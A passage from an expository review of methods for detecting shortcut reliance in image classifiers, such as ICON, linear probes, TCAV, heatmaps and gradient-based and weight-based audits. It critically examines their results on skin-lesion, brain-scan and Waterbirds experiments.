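In each row the best alternative is a standard regression measure rather than a probe or a TCAV score. (Part of the error of probes and TCAV comes from the difference in scale, because their scores aren't shares of variance.)

ICON's advantage comes largely from ignoring concepts that merely correlate with something in the image. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON gave them grew at most 1.2 times. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while the closest alternative needed about 5,000 to match it in the layer before the logit.

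The simulation suits ICON's rule, though. The concepts that affect the images are independent, so whenever two concepts are correlated, at least one of them has no effect, and the stronger one usually accounts for the whole effect. No correlation between the planted concepts exceeds 0.6. In real images, two correlated concepts can both have an effect, and their correlation can be much higher.

### Artifacts in skin-lesion photographs

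The second experiment used ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Rane and colleagues removed the images that already showed a microscope lens, then made ten versions of the dataset by pasting an artificial lens into 0% to 90% of the melanomas, in steps of 10%. They fine-tuned a VGG16 on each version.

To measure reliance, they tested each network twice, once on images with the same share of artifacts as its training images and once on the same test images without artifacts. The gap in accuracy rose from 0.2 percentage points for the 10% network to 7.0 for the 90% network. These gaps look small because they average over nine classes, and only the melanoma images changed. An overall gap of 7.0 points corresponds to roughly 60 points on melanomas.

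Rane and colleagues then audited all ten networks on the same images, with the lens in 10% of the melanomas. ICON's score for the lens at the logits rose from about 0% to 43% as the bias in training increased. This score is the lens's share of the variance that the named concepts and classes explain, not of the total variance.

Early convolutional layers encoded the lens both in the clean network and in the one trained with the lens in 40% of the melanomas. In the clean network, the lens disappeared by the fourth layer before the logits, and perhaps somewhat earlier, since Rane and colleagues examined only six layers. In the other network, the lens kept a large share all the way to the logits. Looking only at an early layer would therefore have revealed little about either network.

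The researchers ran two further tests for false alarms. In one, they audited the clean network on images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens was below 1% in the last two layers every time, while the linear probe's score rose with the correlation to as much as 12%. In the other, they used the 40% network and pasted a timestamp, which was in none of the training sets, into some of the audit images that had a lens. The correlation between the two artifacts ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON's score again stayed below 1%. TCAV scores based on a difference between means stayed near 9%, and those based on a classifier varied between 0.5% and 11%.

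Rane and colleagues treat zero as the correct score in both tests, because a network can't learn to rely on an artifact it never saw. But reliance means that the output changes with the concept, and an unfamiliar object can also change the output. The researchers had each photograph with and without the lens, so they could have compared the clean network's logits for the two versions. The tests do show that ICON's scores for these artifacts don't follow the correlation in the audit set, which is an improvement on the probe.

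### When the shortcut almost matches the label

These experiments leave out an important case, in which a network relies on a shortcut that nearly coincides with the label in the audit set. A hospital whose photographs resemble the training data would be in this position.

Suppose a network's logit is

bird + 0.9 × background,

with each coded as +1 or −1, and their correlation in the audit set is ρ. The variance of the logit is 1 + 0.81 + 1.8ρ. ICON ranks the bird first and credits it with (1 + 0.9ρ)², so the background gets only 0.81(1 − ρ²).

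| Logit | Correlation in the audit set | Bird's share | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird + 0.9 × background | 0 | 55% | 45% |
| bird + 0.9 × background | 0.9 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.9 × bird + background | 0.9 | 4% | 96% |

The first two rows show the same network, and switching the background changes its logit by 1.8 in both. The correlated audit set makes the background look negligible. In the third row the background matters only slightly more, but its share rises from 4% to 96% because it now ranks first. With ρ = 0.9, the covariances that determine the ranking are 1.81 and 1.80, so chance could easily reverse the order in a sample of a few hundred images.

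ICON would still catch a network that uses only the background. It is less reliable when a network uses the core feature a little more than the shortcut, which is a common result of training on biased images. The weights v give some warning of this, since nearly equal weights for the bird and the background indicate that the method can't reliably tell how much the network uses each. An auditor could also add images that break the correlation, or draw a more balanced sample from the existing ones.

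### What a share of variance leaves out

ICON is linear, so it can miss part of a concept's effect even when the concept is on the list. The earlier unit, for example, computes max(0, bird + background − 1), which is 1 for a waterbird on water and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the bird and the background each explain a third of the unit's variance. The last third comes from the combination of the two, which a weighted sum can't reproduce even though both concepts are on the list. Rane and colleagues note that the unexplained share mixes missing concepts with nonlinear encoding. That share was around 80% or more in every hidden layer examined in the skin-lesion networks.

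The opposite problem is variance that the network never uses. In ToyBrains, 13 of the concepts affect the image but are unrelated to the outcome. These concepts account for 72–84% of the *correct* importance two layers before the logit, but only 1–2% at the logit. Even an error-free method would therefore assign most of the importance in that hidden layer to concepts that later layers mostly discard. A concept with a small share can also still determine the answer, as Lampinen and colleagues found for hard features.

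Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept from layer to layer instead of reading only one layer. This helps because the logits are the output, so a concept that explains much of their variance on a well-balanced audit set probably does affect the prediction. But even there the score depends on how common the concept is, because a rare concept has little variance. Rulers appear in about 1% of the ISIC photographs, so a ruler would contribute only about 4% as much variance to a logit as a concept present in half of the images, even if both moved the logit equally far whenever they appeared.

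### Sex and age in brain scans

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two networks whose shortcuts they didn't know in advance, using brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They supplied 30 concepts, including sex, income, blood pressure and the position of the scanner table.

One network had to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported never doing so, and it was right 60.0% of the time. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's logit to sex and, after accounting for sex, almost none to drinking. A linear probe, by contrast, gave high scores to drinking, body mass index and past addiction as well as to sex.

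A simple calculation supports ICON's result. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of about 0.23, so a classifier that identified sex perfectly and used nothing else would score about (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5%. The network could therefore have reached its 60.0% without detecting any sign of drinking. When the researchers trained another network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. About a third of the advantage over guessing remained, which could come from a weak signal of drinking or from some other shortcut. Testing the original network on the balanced sample, rather than training a new one, would have checked its reliance on sex more directly.

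The other network estimated a person's age from the scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to age and under 1% to all the other concepts together. After age, the probe scored highest for employment status. We should expect this because the probe's only input was the network's output, a single number estimating age. Retired people are older, so that number helps predict whether someone is retired, whatever the network used to produce it.

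The researchers checked eight concepts that ICON or the probe had ranked highly:

- **Breaking the correlation with age.** They drew test samples in which a concept no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error with its error on ordinary samples of the same ages. The error never changed by more than 0.07 years on average, and no change was statistically significant. They couldn't build such samples for employment status or for the date of the scan, the top choices of the probe and ICON respectively.
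- **Looking for leftover dependence.** They tested whether the estimates still depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other seven. Three concepts passed: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often people drink alcohol. These were ICON's top three after age, although each had a share of 0.4% or less.

The results agree with ICON, but a concept that explains under 1% of the variance could still matter, because researchers want to use the gap between estimated and actual age as a sign of disease. That gap comes from the 23% of the variance that age doesn't explain, so a concept that explains 1% of the total could account for about 4% of that 23%. The other 22% of the total variance is unexplained, and could reflect real differences in how brains age, a shortcut missing from the list, or errors.

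### Shortcuts that nobody has named

ICON can score only the concepts that someone has thought to label. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether common explanation methods would help someone who didn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds.

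They also verified that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added the planted signal to signal-free images that a network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction switched to the affected class. They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

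One group of methods produces heatmaps of the pixels that matter for a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the ranges across four heatmap methods for the tag in hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
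| Shortcut network against clean network, on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 |
| Shortcut network against clean network, on tagged images | 0.51–0.68 |
| Clean network on tagged images, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.61 |

The top row shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspected shortcut if it is visible and the auditor uses images that contain it. The result in the bottom row is a serious problem, because the heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that didn't rely on it. Heatmaps were unreliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

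The second row represents an auditor who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the shortcut. But three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 here, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. The heatmaps of two clean networks might differ just as much, and comparing them would have shown whether the shortcut was the reason.

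TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those specific concepts, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of the shortcut and clean networks. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who had not been warned of a possible shortcut gave the shortcut networks a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested, which was more cautious but not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the networks, with a median of 2.

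#### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see it. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from, and tested the classifier on explanations from new networks.

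On 3dshapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, the classifier was 99–100% accurate with heatmaps. It was still 98–100% accurate on images that lacked the artifact and came from classes unrelated to it. On dSprites, a set of plain two-dimensional shapes, accuracy on such images was only 59–69%.

The study's title refers to "unknown" correlations, but the classifier was trained on 70 networks with the artifact it was meant to detect. An auditor who has one network and doesn't know the shortcut has no such examples to train on. Still, the experiment supports the suspicion that the differences in Adebayo and colleagues' second row could be informative.

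#### Using the network's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts using only a trained network and an audit set with class labels. For each class, they take the images that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches, and collect the patches' activations in the last hidden layer. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to find about ten directions and describe each patch's activations as a sum of these directions with non-negative weights. A direction might represent waves or feathers.

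They then examine the mistakes. For each misclassified image, they shift its activations a in the direction that makes the correct label more likely:

a′ = a − d · ∇L(a),

where L is the network's loss for the correct label and d is the size of the step. Suppose the network has labelled a waterbird in a forest "landbird". The bird is already there, so its direction is probably active before the step, and the step tends to switch on the direction for waves. For a landbird on a lake that the network has labelled "waterbird", the step tends to switch waves off. A direction's bias score is the average of two net rates, how often the step switches it on for missed members of the class and how often the step switches it off for images wrongly assigned to the class. Vitry and colleagues flag anything above 0.55.

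On Waterbirds, the flagged directions mostly matched the background, with vegetation standing out for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. Removing the flagged directions from the activations raised accuracy in the worst cell from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random directions gave 43.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% by retraining the last layer, but they used a larger network and background labels.

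The CelebA results are harder to interpret. Worst-cell accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the flagged directions correlated only weakly with sex. They covered lips, eye make-up and hair, and one of them responded to patches of long blond hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that this direction may represent the hair's shape, but it could also represent blondness, the core feature. The method assumes that a missed member of the class already shows the core feature clearly. If shadow darkens the hair and the network misses the image, the step will switch "blond" on, and the core feature will look like a shortcut.

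To see how the audit set affects the results, the researchers trained networks on a ten-colour version of Colored-MNIST, in which each digit appears in its own colour 95% of the time. They audited the networks on images with the same correlation, with no correlation, and with a different pairing of digits and colours. Before any removal, accuracy in the worst cell was 31.2%.

| Audit set | Directions flagged | Worst cell, flagged directions removed | Worst cell, random directions removed |
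|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation | 4.9 | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| No correlation | 5.7 | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Different pairing | 2.7 | 30.4% | 19.1% |

In all three cases the flagged directions were more closely related to colour than the others, but on average the method missed at least four of the ten colours. The bias score was also less clear when the audit set had the same correlation as the training set, because the network made fewer of the mistakes the method needs. Removing the flagged directions never helped, and Vitry and colleagues think this is because the directions for colour also contained information about the digits' shapes.

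The method also produces false alarms. In networks trained without the colour bias, it flagged between one and two directions per network on average at the researchers' threshold of 0.55, though they report that no direction scored above 0.7. The flagged directions had almost no correlation with colour, and removing them cut worst-cell accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with the other.

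#### Reading connections from the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts in vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and exchange information between them. They train a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the fully connected part of each layer. The transcoder does this with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that each is easier to interpret. A feature s has output vectors that write to later layers, and a feature t has an input vector that determines what activates it. The connection between them is

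w(s → t) = (sum of s's output vectors over the layers in between) · (t's input vector).

This number depends only on the transcoder's weights, not on any image. Chen and colleagues pick the late feature that most influences a class's logit, then look for earlier features that are strongly connected to it but seldom active in images of that class. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this rule picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", two shortcuts that earlier work had already reported. Chen and colleagues show only these two classes, so readers can't tell how often the rule is right.

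The rule for finding shortcuts may also pick out accidental connections, because it looks for strong connections between features that are rarely active together. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues warn that such connections can arise by accident, so they multiply each connection by how often both features are active. In one test, they disabled the ten features with the strongest uncorrected connections, and the accuracy of the image-and-text model CLIP fell from 60% to 48%. When they chose the ten by the corrected connections, it fell to 22%.

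The rule would miss many of the biases discussed so far. A shortcut usually forms because the concept is *common* in the class. Water is behind 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, so the rule would classify it as a genuine feature of the class. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining images from three datasets, which works only if the datasets don't have the same bias. If most photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach in every dataset, the rule will still classify the beach as a genuine feature.

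Chen and colleagues' test on Waterbirds examines whether a bias can be removed rather than discovered, since people had already sorted the images by background. They traced the features that CLIP uses on land backgrounds and on water backgrounds, then disabled those that appeared in only one of the two sets. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, and accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Disabling random features gave 22% and 100%, so disabling features can make one answer more common regardless of the bird. The paper reports no results for birds on water. If accuracy for landbirds on water had fallen sharply, part of the gain would come from a general shift towards answering "waterbird".
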